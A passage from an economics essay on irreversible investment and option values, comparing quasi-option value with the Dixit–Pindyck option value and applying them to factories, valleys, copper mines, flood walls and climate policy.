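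The effect of changing one quantity in the formula also depends on which others are held fixed. Suppose the interest rate doubles to 8 per cent, with volatility at 0.2. Pindyck held the cost of waiting fixed, in which case the multiple rises from 2.0 to 2.8. McDonald and Siegel held the growth rate fixed, in which case the cost of waiting also doubles and the multiple falls to 1.6. Both calculations are correct, so a claim such as "higher interest rates make firms wait longer" is ambiguous unless it specifies what is held fixed.

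The equation for F also assumes that investors can trade something whose price moves exactly in step with the project's value. That is reasonable for a copper mine or an oil field, but Pindyck noted that it may fail for a new product unrelated to any existing one. The firm can still solve the problem by choosing its own discount rate, but no theory determines the correct rate. Dianetti, Ferrari and Xu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Real Option Models*, add that firms often have imprecise estimates of growth, volatility and the discount rate, or find that these change over time. They propose an algorithm that learns the threshold from experience, but it needs many trial runs, which a firm with one mine to open does not have.

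### Getting some of the money back

So far we have assumed that the widget firm could recover none of the 800 it spends on the factory. Suppose instead that it could sell the factory next year. A resale price below 550 would make no difference, because the factory is worth 550 in the bad case if the firm keeps running it. As with the machine, a full refund would make building today the better choice, here by 27. The two choices are equal at a resale price of 740. The firm should therefore wait unless it can recover at least 92.5 per cent of the cost, so a loss of a tenth on resale is enough to justify waiting.

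Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, found a similar pattern in a model where the price never settles and the firm can open and close as often as it likes. Their plant costs $1 million and makes 10 million units a year with no running costs, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If the firm can always get its full $1 million back, it should run the plant whenever the price is above 1 cent, because at 1 cent a year's sales bring in $100,000, the same as the interest on $1 million. The firm is in effect renting the plant, so it doesn't need to forecast anything.

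If the firm can recover only 98 per cent, it should open at 1.2 cents and close at 0.8 cents. If it can recover nothing, their formula puts the opening price at about 1.4 cents. Losing the first 2 per cent of resale value therefore raises the opening price roughly half as much as losing all of it would. Abel and Eberly had already noticed this uneven response in their 1996 analysis of partly reversible investment. Davis and Cairns concluded that slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones and nothing in common with reversible ones.

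That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Their plant has an unusually low cost of waiting, 1 per cent a year. In an example by Dixit and Pindyck that includes running costs, the opening and closing prices change much less as resale value varies. But few real projects are close to fully reversible. Davis and Cairns cite one estimate that American manufacturers can recover 87 per cent of what they pay for equipment, and another of 28 per cent for aerospace plants. The widget firm should wait even if it could recover 87 per cent of its investment.

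Being able to stop production limits a firm's future losses, but it doesn't recover the money already invested. Pindyck considered a firm that spends 100 on a project, makes one unit a year at a cost of 10, and can pause and restart for free. At 4 per cent interest and with a constant price, the firm should invest once the price passes 14, which covers the running cost and the interest. With a price volatility of 0.2, it should wait until the price reaches 23.8, and with a volatility of 0.4, until the price reaches 34.9.

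### Why firms stay too long and return too late

Leaving an industry can be as irreversible as entering it. A mine owner who closes has to reclaim the land, and reopening is expensive because an abandoned mine can flood or cave in. In 1989 Dixit analysed a firm that pays one fixed cost to enter a market and another to leave it. Suppose the project from before, with a running cost of 10 and an entry cost of 100 at 4 per cent interest, also costs 50 to leave. If the price were sure to stay at its current level, the firm should enter above 14 and leave only below 8, since staying in at a small loss would be cheaper than paying to leave. Dixit showed that uncertainty pushes the entry price higher and the exit price lower.

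When the price is between the level that justifies entering a market and the level that justifies leaving it, a firm already in the market should stay and a firm outside should keep out. Two otherwise identical firms can therefore be right to make opposite choices, depending on past prices as well as today's. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause. Pindyck used it to explain why many copper mines built when prices were high in the 1970s were still open in the mid-1980s, when the real price was at its lowest since the Great Depression. It may also explain why foreign firms that a strong dollar drew into the American market in the 1980s stayed after the dollar weakened.

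### What firms do in practice

Pindyck admitted in 1990 that economists had hardly tested the theory. It was clear that uncertainty should depress irreversible investment, but not by how much.

Harchaoui and Lasserre (1995), in *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, ran one of the first statistical tests of the theory, on Canadian copper mines. Mines suit such a test because their equipment is expensive to move and, once the owner has confirmed the deposit, the main uncertainty is the price of copper. Earlier work could explain how much capacity mines built but not when. Harchaoui and Lasserre calculated what each expansion was worth, given the price of copper, input costs, taxes, ore reserves and ore quality. From this they derived the copper price at which the owner should invest, and they estimated the timing and size of the investments together. They rejected the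 NPV rule and found that the option model explained both timing and size satisfactorily. The published version (Harchaoui and Lasserre, 2001) added simulations in which the copper price tends to return to a normal level, and these suggested that the results do not depend crucially on assuming that the price follows a random walk.

This is good evidence that some owners behave roughly as the theory recommends, in an industry that fits it unusually well. It is only weak evidence about industries with resaleable equipment or several large sources of uncertainty. The test also left out the time it takes to build a mine, which matters.

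Studies of manufacturing cover many more kinds of firm but test a weaker prediction, that more uncertainty means less investment. In theory, the opposite is also possible. A firm that can quickly hire more workers when prices are high gains more from a price rise than it loses from an equal fall, so uncertainty could make extra capacity more attractive. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, a study of American manufacturing firms, found that uncertainty reduced investment and found no sign of the opposite effect. Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen's 2007 article on British manufacturers found that when demand rose, the first-year response of investment was typically half as large at firms with fairly high uncertainty (the upper quartile) as at firms with fairly low uncertainty (the lower quartile). Both findings fit the prediction, but neither shows that firms wait until a project is worth twice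 its cost, or any other particular multiple.

Marmer and Slade (2018), in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, studied the opening dates of American copper mines. They pointed out that the usual effect of uncertainty can reverse when projects are large and slow to build.

Suppose the firm can build the widget factory in two stages, paying 100 to start and 700 a year later to finish. It will know the widget price before the second payment and can abandon the project then. If the price will be 150 or 50, starting now is worth 332 and waiting a year is worth 347, so the firm should wait. If the price will be 200 or 0, which has the same average but a wider spread, starting now is worth 582 and waiting is worth 574, so the firm should start.

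The bad news principle fails here because the firm learns the price while it is still building. If the news is bad, a firm that has started loses only the 100 it spent. If the news is good, a firm that waited opens a year late and misses a year of sales at the high price, and that loss grows with the price. Greater uncertainty is then a reason to start, provided the first step is cheap and the firm can still abandon the rest.

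## Are the two option values the same, and can either be added to an expected value?

In the valley example, the planner could subtract the QOV of 22.5 from the value of developing. In the widget factory example, the firm did not need to subtract the Dixit–Pindyck option value of 86, because any positive option value meant that it should wait. Economists argued for more than a decade about whether these are two versions of one quantity. The answer matters when correcting an expected value for irreversibility, because an adjustment that is right for one calculation can make another wrong.

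### Fisher's claim and its refutation

Fisher argued in 1997 that the two values are formally equivalent, and published the argument in 2000. He started from Dixit and Pindyck's formula for option value, which is what an opportunity is worth if its owner uses it at the best time minus what it is worth if the owner must decide today. Fisher put the payoffs of the preservation problem into both parts and cancelled the common terms. This left the average of the maximum minus the maximum of the averages, which is the formula for QOV. He thought the result gave environmental economists a "license" to borrow from the much larger literature on real options and financial call options. *A comment on "An arbitrage-free approach to quasi-option value"* points out that Coggins and Ramezani had also treated the two values as identical in 1998.

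The cancelling is a mistake because each part of the formula is the larger of two values, so the terms cancel only if waiting is the better choice in both parts. In the valley, the best plan with the signal is to wait, which is worth 72.5, but without it the best plan is to develop at once, which is worth 60. The Dixit–Pindyck value is therefore 12.5, while the QOV is 22.5.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaws in Fisher's proof. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the QOV and a postponement value, which is the gain or loss from delaying the project without learning anything. In the valley, the postponement value is 50 − 60 = −10 and the QOV is 22.5, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 12.5. For the widget firm, the postponement value is −27, the net cost of delay, and the QOV is 114, so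 the Dixit–Pindyck value is 86 (the figures are rounded). Bernanke's rule compares the same two amounts, the QOV and the net cost of delay.

Fisher wrote a one-page reply in 2005. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), a conference paper that reviews the dispute, he conceded that the two values are equal only in special cases.

Fisher had also argued in words that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. That is true of the machine in the first section, but a project whose value is growing can be worth postponing even when there is nothing to learn.

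### When the two values agree

Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, thought that both sides had overlooked something. Fisher had tacitly assumed that a planner who expects no news would hold off today, while Mensink and Requate had assumed that this planner would go ahead. Either can happen. Expecting news can turn a decision to build into a decision to wait, but never the reverse, which leaves three possibilities:

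- If the planner would wait with or without the news, the two values are equal, subject to a condition explained below.
- If the planner would build without the news but wait with it, the Dixit–Pindyck value is smaller than the QOV, because delay has a cost.
- If the planner would build in either case, the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, although the QOV may still be positive.

The valley went through all three earlier, as the immediate payoff from developing rose from 2 to 15 to 30.

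A now-or-never comparison assumes that a project turned down today is gone for good, but a planner who waits without news can still build later, which may be valuable. Suppose that developing the valley now costs 5 today instead of paying 15, and that development pays 60 later instead of 45. Developing now is worth 55, and preserving the valley for ever is worth 50. Waiting without news is worth 60, because the planner can develop next period and avoid today's cost. Waiting with news is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. The QOV is the gain over waiting without news, 80 − 60 = 20, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the gain over the best now-or-never choice, 80 − 55 = 25. The two values differ even though the planner waits with or without the news.

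### Traeger's definitions and decision rules

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gave the general relation between the two values. It uses the expected values of four courses of action, which we can label as follows:

- A is acting now.
- N is never acting.
- W is waiting without news, so that the planner may act later but knows no more then than today.
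- L is waiting with news and then choosing.

As before, news makes no difference to A. The definitions are then:

NPV = A − N

SOV = W − N

QOV = L − W

Dixit–Pindyck option value = max(A, L) − max(A, N)

The SOV is the value of being able to act later instead of never, if the planner learns nothing new. The QOV is the value that new information adds to the SOV. Neither can be negative, since a planner who can act later can always decline.

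Traeger derived a decision rule from each approach:

1. Act now only if the NPV is greater than QOV + SOV. If it is smaller, postpone.
2. Postpone if the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive. If it is zero, act now if the NPV is positive, and otherwise never act.

The first rule follows from the definitions. QOV + SOV is (L − W) + (W − N) = L − N, and the NPV is A − N, so comparing them is the same as comparing L with A, which is the planner's choice. In the second rule, the Dixit–Pindyck formula already includes this comparison, since its value is positive only if waiting beats both acting now and never acting.

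Traeger's equation for the link between the two values has a correction term for each special case, but it can be shortened to one line:

Dixit–Pindyck option value = max(0, QOV + SOV − max(NPV, 0))

The Dixit–Pindyck value is the value of waiting minus any positive NPV of acting now, which the planner could have had today. A negative NPV isn't subtracted, because the planner could have avoided that loss by never acting. If acting now is best, the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero instead of negative, because the planner doesn't have to use the option to wait.

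### Two worked examples

In Traeger's first example, a project costs 1 and pays either 2 or 0, with equal probability. The planner can start today, before knowing the payoff, or wait until next period and learn it first. Delay multiplies both the cost and the payoff by a discount factor β, the value today of receiving 1 next period.

The average payoff equals the cost, so the NPV is 0. Waiting without news is also worth 0, so the SOV is 0. With news, the planner starts the project only in the good case and then gains 1 next period. That gain is worth β/2 on average today, so the QOV and the Dixit–Pindyck value are both β/2. Each exceeds the NPV, so the planner should wait.

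Traeger then lowered the good payoff to 1.5, which makes the NPV −0.25. Both option values fall to β/4 and still agree. Waiting is better than acting now by β/4 + 0.25, but the 0.25 is the expected loss from acting now, which a planner could also avoid by turning the project down.

In the second example, the good payoff rises to 4, so the NPV is 1. Waiting without news delays that gain by one period, so the SOV is β. Waiting with news gives the planner a gain of 3 half the time, which is worth 3β/2. The QOV is the difference, β/2. This is the same as in the first example because the news still lets the planner avoid spending 1 on a project that pays nothing.

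The Dixit–Pindyck value is now 3β/2 − 1, or zero if that is negative. Waiting is better if β is above 2/3. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, β is above 2/3 if the news arrives within about four years.

The table puts these cases beside the valley and the widget factory, with rounded figures:

| Case | NPV | SOV | QOV | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best choice today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 2 or 0, β = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Wait |
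| Pays 4 or 0, β = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Wait |
| Pays 4 or 0, β = 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | Act |
| Valley, developing pays 15 today | 10 | 0 | 22.5 | 12.5 | Wait |
| Widget factory | 300 | 273 | 114 | 86 | Wait |

### The same quantities as financial options

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* shows that traders have names for most of these quantities. A European option can be used only on one fixed date, while an American option can be used at any time up to that date. The right to build the widget factory this year or next is an American call option. Its "intrinsic value" is the 300 the firm would get by deciding today, and its "time value" is the rest of what the option is worth. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the time value, 386 − 300 = 86.

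The QOV corresponds to a much less common contract, which traders call a "dealer's choice" chooser option. The seller decides whether the buyer ends up with a put or a call, so the contract is always worth the smaller of the two. Here, the put is the right to sell the factory for 800 next year. The firm would use it only in the bad case, when the factory is worth 550, and the put is worth 114 today. A European call on the factory, which can be used only next year, is worth 386. The QOV is therefore 114, and adding the SOV to it gives the value of the European call.

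The paper concludes that the QOV is of little use in practice, because it ignores what acting today would bring in and needs a fixed date for the later decision, which a copper mine or a forest may not have. Both points are correct, and they are good reasons to prefer the Dixit–Pindyck value for making the decision, but the QOV still helps to explain it. In the second row of the table, the SOV of 0.9 is less than the NPV of 1, so the planner should act now unless news is coming. The Dixit–Pindyck value of 0.35 doesn't show that the case for delay depends entirely on the news.

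The paper also wrongly rejects Hanemann's claim that the QOV is never smaller than the value of information. It points to projects whose Dixit–Pindyck value exceeds their QOV, as in the altered valley, where they are 25 and 20. That objection works only if one treats the Dixit–Pindyck value as a value of information. In the valley, the best plan without the news is to wait and develop later, which is worth 60, and the best plan with it is worth 80, so the information is worth 20, the same as the QOV.

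### What goes wrong without the simple option value

The QOV should be compared with the cost of waiting, not with the NPV. The NPV measures building now against never building, but a firm that waits can still build later. For the widget factory, building now is worth 300 and building next year, even without news, is worth 273 today, so waiting costs 27. The QOV of 114 is larger, so the firm should wait. A planner who has read only Arrow and Fisher might instead compare 114 with 300, build today, and lose the 86 that the firm could have gained by waiting.

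The SOV is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the hurdle too low. If the QOV alone exceeds the NPV, the planner can safely postpone. Otherwise, the planner has to account for the SOV before deciding.

Subtracting the Dixit–Pindyck value from the NPV is the same mistake. For the widget factory, it gives 300 − 86 = 214, which is positive and seems to favour building. But the 86 is already the value of waiting minus the 300, so only its sign matters for the decision.

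### When an expected value needs a correction

The right charge depends on what the original estimate compared acting now with. For Traeger's second example with β at 0.9, the possibilities are:

| The estimate compares acting now with | Apparent advantage of acting now | Charge to subtract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acting | 1.00 | QOV + SOV = 1.35 | −0.35 |
| Waiting, then choosing without news | 0.10 | QOV = 0.45 | −0.35 |
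| Waiting, learning, then choosing | −0.35 | None | −0.35 |

All three rows give the same answer if the planner uses the charge that matches the comparison. An estimate in the last row already includes the full value of waiting, so an extra charge for irreversibility would count that value twice.

In the valley, the planner should develop only if doing so yields more than 27.5 today. A planner who ignores the signal sets this hurdle at 5. A planner who compares developing with waiting and learning, and then also subtracts the QOV from the value of developing, counts the QOV twice and sets the hurdle at 50. If developing yields 49 today, it is worth 94 and waiting is worth 72.5, so this planner loses 21.5 by waiting. The loss from either error can approach 22.5, whether the planner develops the valley when waiting is better or waits when development should go ahead.

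The same test applies to the reviewer in the first section, who has one plan that scores 10 with an irreversible step and another that scores 8 and leaves every later choice open. If the 8 is based on making those later choices using what is learned in the meantime, the first plan is better by 2 and needs no further margin. If the 8 is based on fixing those choices today, it is too low, and the reviewer needs to know by how much.

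The charge is somewhat circular, since calculating it exactly requires L, and anyone who knows L can compare it with A directly. It is most useful to someone who receives an estimate that another person made without allowing for delay. The recipient may not need L, because if the project would still look worth doing later without news, the expected loss from a mistake is the QOV and Bernanke's rule is enough.

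### What official guidance recommends

The OECD chapter warns analysts against listing QOV as another benefit of preserving an environmental asset, alongside recreation or clean water. It quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who describe QOV as a gain from better decision-making and say that anyone who already plans decisions in sequence doesn't need to calculate it. The chapter recommends using a decision tree with a branch for waiting.

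The chapter's terminology is less careful. Whenever waiting is best, the figure it calls QOV is Traeger's Dixit–Pindyck value, so that figure shouldn't be used in his first rule. The chapter cites Traeger for the distinction between the two concepts, but its conclusion describes them as the same.

The chapter also reports a study whose results an analyst could easily double count. Corrigan, Kling and Zhao surveyed 158 people about improving the water at Clear Lake in Iowa. People who might learn more by waiting a year will offer less to have the improvement now, because paying now gives up that chance. The estimated reduction was more than 75 per cent of average willingness to pay. The sample is small, and the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere. But if survey answers already include such a reduction, an analyst who uses them to measure a project's benefits and then subtracts an option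 charge makes the deduction twice.

British guidance treats flexibility as a feature of the options being compared. The UK government's *Accounting for the effects of climate change*, which supplements the Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book, recommends real options analysis for projects that are hard to reverse. Its example is a choice between two flood walls, with an even chance of severe climate change. A standard wall costs 100 and brings benefits of 170 if the change is severe and nothing otherwise, so its NPV is −15. The alternative is to spend 60 on groundworks for a wall that can be raised later for another 50, once the severity is clear.

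The guidance gives the second plan an NPV of +5 because it mistakenly uses a payoff of 70 in the severe case. The stated costs leave 170 − 60 − 50 = 60, which makes the NPV 0. The upgradeable wall is still better than the standard one.

The plan breaks even only because the government can see how the climate develops before deciding whether to upgrade. If it had to commit to the upgrade today, the plan would cost 110 for an average benefit of 85, a loss of 25. Waiting avoids the 50 cost of the upgrade half the time, an average saving of 25 that offsets the loss. The decision tree already includes this saving, so adding another 25 for flexibility would count it twice and make a project that breaks even seem clearly worthwhile. The guidance adds no such bonus, and it notes that the saving depends on someone monitoring the climate so that officials know when to upgrade.

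HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* lists a pilot and a phased rollout among the ways to carry out a proposal, alongside doing everything quickly. Officials first rate these choices green, amber or red, then compare the surviving combinations by cost-benefit analysis. They therefore compare any surviving flexible plans on the same terms as the others, which is consistent with the theory. But officials drop any choice rated red, so if they reject a pilot at that stage, nobody calculates the value of what they would have learned from it.

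## Does the prospect of better information always favour the reversible choice?

The planner could only develop all of the valley or none of it. Many real choices are about how much to commit, such as how many hectares to clear or how far to cut emissions. In such cases, the prospect of better information can lead a careful decision-maker to commit more today. Since about 1980, economists have tried to work out when this happens, and they disagree about how often it matters.

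### Choosing how much to develop

In the valley, news could only tip the decision towards preserving, because it added nothing for a planner who had already developed. The same reasoning covers any number of choices. Let W(x) be what a first choice x is worth without news, and let I(x) be what news adds for someone who has already chosen x, so that with news the choice is worth W(x) + I(x). If I(x) is higher for more flexible choices, news never makes the best first choice less flexible. The choice that was best without news has the highest W, and any less flexible choice has a lower W and no higher I, so it is still worth less with news. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, states that the irreversibility effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility.

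Suppose the planner can develop any fraction of the valley and every hectare is alike. Each 1 per cent developed brings in 0.15 today. Without the signal, it costs 0.05 later, so the planner should develop every hectare. With the signal, it costs 0.275 later, so the planner should develop none. Partial development is never best, because the same comparison applies to every hectare. This is why Arrow and Fisher's result covers linear benefits as well as all-or-nothing choices.

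Suppose instead that the best building land goes first, so that developing a fraction x of the valley pays 35x − 20x² today. Developing the whole valley still pays 15. Without the signal, the planner should keep developing until the next bit of land yields 5 per unit, at 75 per cent of the valley. With the signal, the planner should stop when the yield falls to 27.5, at 19 per cent. The QOV of 22.5 is the difference between these two yields, and it now applies to each unit of land. The irreversibility effect still holds, because the signal is worth 22.5 times the fraction left undeveloped.

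Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found that irreversibility generally favours a smaller scale than a short-sighted planner would choose. But if expanding an investment later carries a fixed cost, the best scale can be smaller than, equal to, or larger than the short-sighted planner's choice.

### Epstein's condition

Larry Epstein published the first general test in 1980. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) review it and later conditions in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*.

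The decision-maker chooses x today, then receives a signal, updates their beliefs π about the state of the world z, and makes a second choice x₂ from whatever options x has left open. The best that they can then expect is the value function:

J(x, π) = max over x₂ of E[B(x, x₂, z)]

Here B is the later benefit, and the average uses the beliefs π. Write Jₓ for the slope of J with respect to x, which is what one more unit of commitment today adds to later benefits. Epstein's theorem has two parts:

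- If Jₓ is a concave function of π, a more informative signal makes the best x no greater.
- If Jₓ is a convex function of π, a more informative signal makes the best x no smaller.

A better signal spreads later beliefs more widely around the same average. If the slope is concave in those beliefs, this lowers its average by Jensen's inequality, so one more unit of x is worth less and the decision-maker should choose less of it. The opposite is true if the slope is convex.

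In the valley, let p be the planner's later probability that preserving pays 100. Then J = 45x + (1 − x) × max(100p, 45), and the slope is:

Jₓ = −max(100p − 45, 0)

This slope is concave in p. Without news, p stays at 0.5 and the slope is −5. With perfect news, p becomes 1 or 0 and the slope is −55 or 0, an average of −27.5. The sizes of these slopes, 5 and 27.5, are the two hurdles that development had to clear earlier.

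The theorem concerns how learning affects a first choice and does not mention irreversibility. Limits on later choices matter only if they change the shape of J. The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition. If the slope is concave for some beliefs and convex for others, the theorem does not apply, and better information may raise or lower the best x.

Epstein applied the test to five models. The irreversibility effect held in the three with separable benefits, meaning that the first choice affects later benefits only by limiting the later choice. In the other two, which modelled a saver and a firm, the first choice also affected later benefits directly, and the result depended on the parameter values. Epstein concluded that the effect fails when benefits are not separable.

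### A saver and a factory

Suppose the saver lives for three periods and has 100 to spend over them. Spending is the irreversible act, since money spent today is not available later. Money saved in the first period earns nothing. Money saved in the second is multiplied by either 4 or ¼, with equal chance, and the saver learns which before deciding how much to save in that period.

The answer depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily a person accepts uneven spending over time in return for more of it in total. The table uses the standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion, for which the elasticity is 1 divided by the coefficient of risk aversion:

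| Elasticity | Saved today without news | Saved today with news |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| ½ | 71.1 | 70.3 |

With an elasticity of 2, the saver saves more when news is coming, as the irreversibility effect predicts. But with an elasticity of ½, they spend more today. They mainly want steady spending, and because news lets them divide their savings better between the last two periods, they can save less.

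The reversal happens because the elasticity determines who gains more from news. News is worth more to someone who has saved more when the elasticity is 2, but to someone who has saved little when it is ½, because a mistake in dividing a small sum does more harm. In the second case, the condition that news should be worth more to the more flexible person fails. The difference in savings is small here, less than 1 in 71, even though the returns are extremely uncertain.

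Epstein's firm chooses its capital today, cannot change it later, and hires workers once it knows more about the price of its product. Suppose output is proportional to the fourth root of capital times the square root of labour, and the price will be 150 or 50, as for the widget factory. Once the firm has hired the best number of workers, its later profit is proportional to the square of the price it plans for. If it learns the price before hiring, the average of those squares is 1.25 times the square of the average price, so any given amount of capital earns 25 per cent more later profit on average. The firm should therefore install 56 per cent more capital than if no news were coming, even though it can never get the money back.

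For a wider class of production functions, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily the firm can replace one with the other. Let μ be the returns to scale, the percentage by which output grows when the firm adds 1 per cent to both inputs. News reduces the best amount of capital if the elasticity is above 1/(1 − μ) and increases it if the elasticity is below. When μ is one half, this threshold is 2.

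### The later conditions

In 1984, Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont proposed a different condition for separable benefits. In their model, a decision-maker chooses today how much to keep and can later use any amount up to that. The irreversibility effect holds if the total value of the first choice is strictly quasi-concave, which here means that it rises to a single peak and then falls.

They supported it with an example in which the effect fails. The planner can keep up to about 7.9 units at no cost, and each further unit costs 1.25 today. Later, using x₂ units of the resource will yield either 2x₂ or 1 − cos x₂, with equal chance. The second payoff rises to 2 at 3.1 units, falls to zero at 6.3, and returns to 2 at 9.4.

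Without news, the planner should keep 8.9 units, because they will use everything they keep, and the last units fall where the wave is climbing. Perfect news lowers the best amount to keep to 7.9 units, because the last units are then useful in only one of the two cases. If the payoff turns out to be the wave, the planner will use 3.1 units and ignore the rest.

In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich looked for a condition on people's preferences. They used two measures of a utility function u, where each prime marks a further derivative:

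- absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, which measures how much a person dislikes a gamble
- absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, which measures how strongly a future risk makes a person save

If the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes, the slope of the value function is concave when prudence is greater than twice risk aversion, and convex when it is smaller. In the model, x is spending that may do harm later, so concavity means that the prospect of better information should reduce spending today.

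With constant relative risk aversion γ and spending c, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c. The condition is then γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. This is the same dividing line as in the savings table, where an elasticity of 2 corresponds to a γ of ½. News makes such a person's later spending vary more with what they learn, which gives a prudent person a reason to spend less today. But it also lets them adapt to what they learn, which makes spending less today less necessary.

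### Are the exceptions special?

Freixas and Laffont, and Gollier and colleagues, presented their conditions for the irreversibility effect as both necessary and sufficient. If they were necessary, the effect would fail whenever the conditions do, which would be often. Narain and colleagues replied that the conditions are only sufficient.

The reply is correct on this point. An example that lacks both the single peak and the effect shows that the effect can fail without a single peak, not that it must. For instance, if the news would never change the later choice, it does not affect the first choice, whatever the shape of the benefits. Similarly, the conditions of Gollier and his co-authors determine exactly when the slope is concave, but a concave slope is only sufficient for the effect.

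The reply about the firm is more debatable. Epstein had treated a smaller stock of capital as the more flexible choice. Narain and colleagues argued that a firm that can neither add nor remove capital should judge flexibility by the range of output it can still produce. If workers can easily replace machines, a small factory leaves the wider range; otherwise a large one does. They proved that the dividing line between these cases is again 1/(1 − μ). So when the prospect of better information makes the firm install more capital, more capital is also the flexible choice, and the irreversibility effect holds.

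This preserves the effect but changes what it means. A manager told that the prospect of better information favours the flexible choice can no longer conclude that the firm should spend less, and needs to know the production function to apply the advice. The original, simpler reading holds if the firm can later sell some of its machines at a loss, because benefits then become separable.

Both sides accept the two remaining failures. Narain and colleagues regarded the wave-shaped payoff as an oddity, since economists normally assume that benefits have a single peak. They also called the saver with a low elasticity a special case, because cost-benefit analysis usually adds up discounted benefits over time, whether or not they arrive evenly.

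They used simulations to test whether the saver's behaviour comes from risk aversion or from a dislike of uneven spending. The standard utility function ties the two together, so they used a more general one that lets each vary separately. They compared savings with perfect news and with none over a wide range of values. News never reduced savings when the elasticity was above 1, however risk-averse the saver, but it could reduce them when the elasticity was below 1, whether risk aversion was high or low. The saver's behaviour therefore comes from the dislike of uneven spending.

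How special the remaining case is depends on the decision. The standard assumption fits a developer or a government agency adding up sums of money, but it may not fit a household living on its savings or a society deciding how much consumption to give up to protect the climate.

### Learning about the climate

Economists have argued most about the irreversibility effect in practice when discussing climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, and we will know more later about the damage it does, so many advisers concluded from Arrow, Fisher and Henry that governments should cut emissions harder now. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot support that conclusion or its opposite.

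A small model shows the difficulty. Society would emit 1 unit in each of two periods if it ignored the damage. Emitting e brings a benefit of e − e²/2, and the damage is θ/2 times the square of total emissions. Nobody can take carbon back out of the air, so emissions in the second period cannot go below zero. If today's emissions are e₁, the slope of the value function depends on the damage that people expect later:

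- If θe₁ is below 1, the slope is −θ(1 + e₁)/(1 + θ), and society still emits something in the second period.
- If θe₁ is above 1, the slope is −θe₁, and society stops emitting.

The first expression is convex in θ until emissions reach zero. The curve bends the other way at that point, so the expression is neither concave nor convex over the whole range.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If society expects no news about θ, it should emit 0.33 units today. If it expects news, it should emit 0.5, because it can later emit 1 unit if the news is good and nothing if it is bad. Here the prospect of better information is a reason to abate less today.

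The prospect of news can instead lower today's emissions if society is likely to want to remove carbon later and can't. Suppose today's benefit is larger, 3e − e²/2, and θ is 0.25 or 0.75. Society should then emit 2.00 without the prospect of news and 1.97 with it. The irreversibility matters because society would want to undo some of today's emissions in the bad case, but the change is slight.

Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect to hold. In their working paper, they also adapted an existing empirical model of warming to include uncertainty, learning and irreversibility. For most parameter values, the prospect of better information lowered the best level of current abatement. One calibrated model cannot settle climate policy, but this result shows that the effect can fail with ordinary estimates of costs and damage.

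### Two irreversibilities that pull apart

Ulph and Ulph left out the other irreversibility in climate policy, which is that governments cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions.

*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) treated pollution control as the flexible choice. Its example was a lake that nutrients from sewage gradually fill with algae. Reducing the inflow later may not bring the trout back, because another species may have replaced them. A government that controls the pollution can allow it again after learning that the lake was safe, but one that does nothing may learn of the danger too late to restore the lake.

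The correction for news can be written as the value of news after controlling pollution minus its value after not controlling it. A positive difference strengthens the case for controlling now. But the sign is not certain in advance, because the government can't recover the money once it has built a treatment plant, so holding off also keeps open the choice of whether to spend it.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, described opposite principles for the two irreversibilities. When damage lasts, the possibility of bad news should make a government act sooner, because it cannot undo past emissions. It also cannot undo spending on lasting equipment, so the possibility of good news should make it hold back. The bad news principle for the widget factory is the same idea applied to an investment that cannot be undone.

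Take a filter that costs 100 and stops a pollutant which may turn out to be harmful or harmless, with equal chance. The truth will be known in a year. Buying now wastes the 100 if the pollutant is harmless, an expected loss of 50. Waiting lets through a year's emissions, which in the harmful case do damage of 15 for every year they remain in the air. Ignoring interest, the choice depends on how long each thing lasts:

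| Pollutant stays for | Filter's resale value | Expected loss from buying now | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 50 | 37.5 | Wait |
| 10 years | 0 | 50 | 75 | Buy |
| 5 years | 60 | 20 | 37.5 | Buy |

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed this tension for climate policy. According to Pindyck, he found in a two-period model that the net effect on today's policy depends on how fast greenhouse gases decay compared with how fast abatement equipment depreciates, and on the expected benefit of abatement.

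### Which one do the models find stronger?

In most of the models that Pindyck reviewed, the sunk cost of abatement matters more. In a second study from 1996, Kolstad adapted DICE, William Nordhaus's climate-economy model, so that people gradually learn whether warming is a big or a small problem. Over 20 ten-year periods, only the irreversibility of the equipment mattered, which favoured less abatement in the near term. Temperatures in the model respond so slowly that society could always correct course later by cutting emissions slightly.

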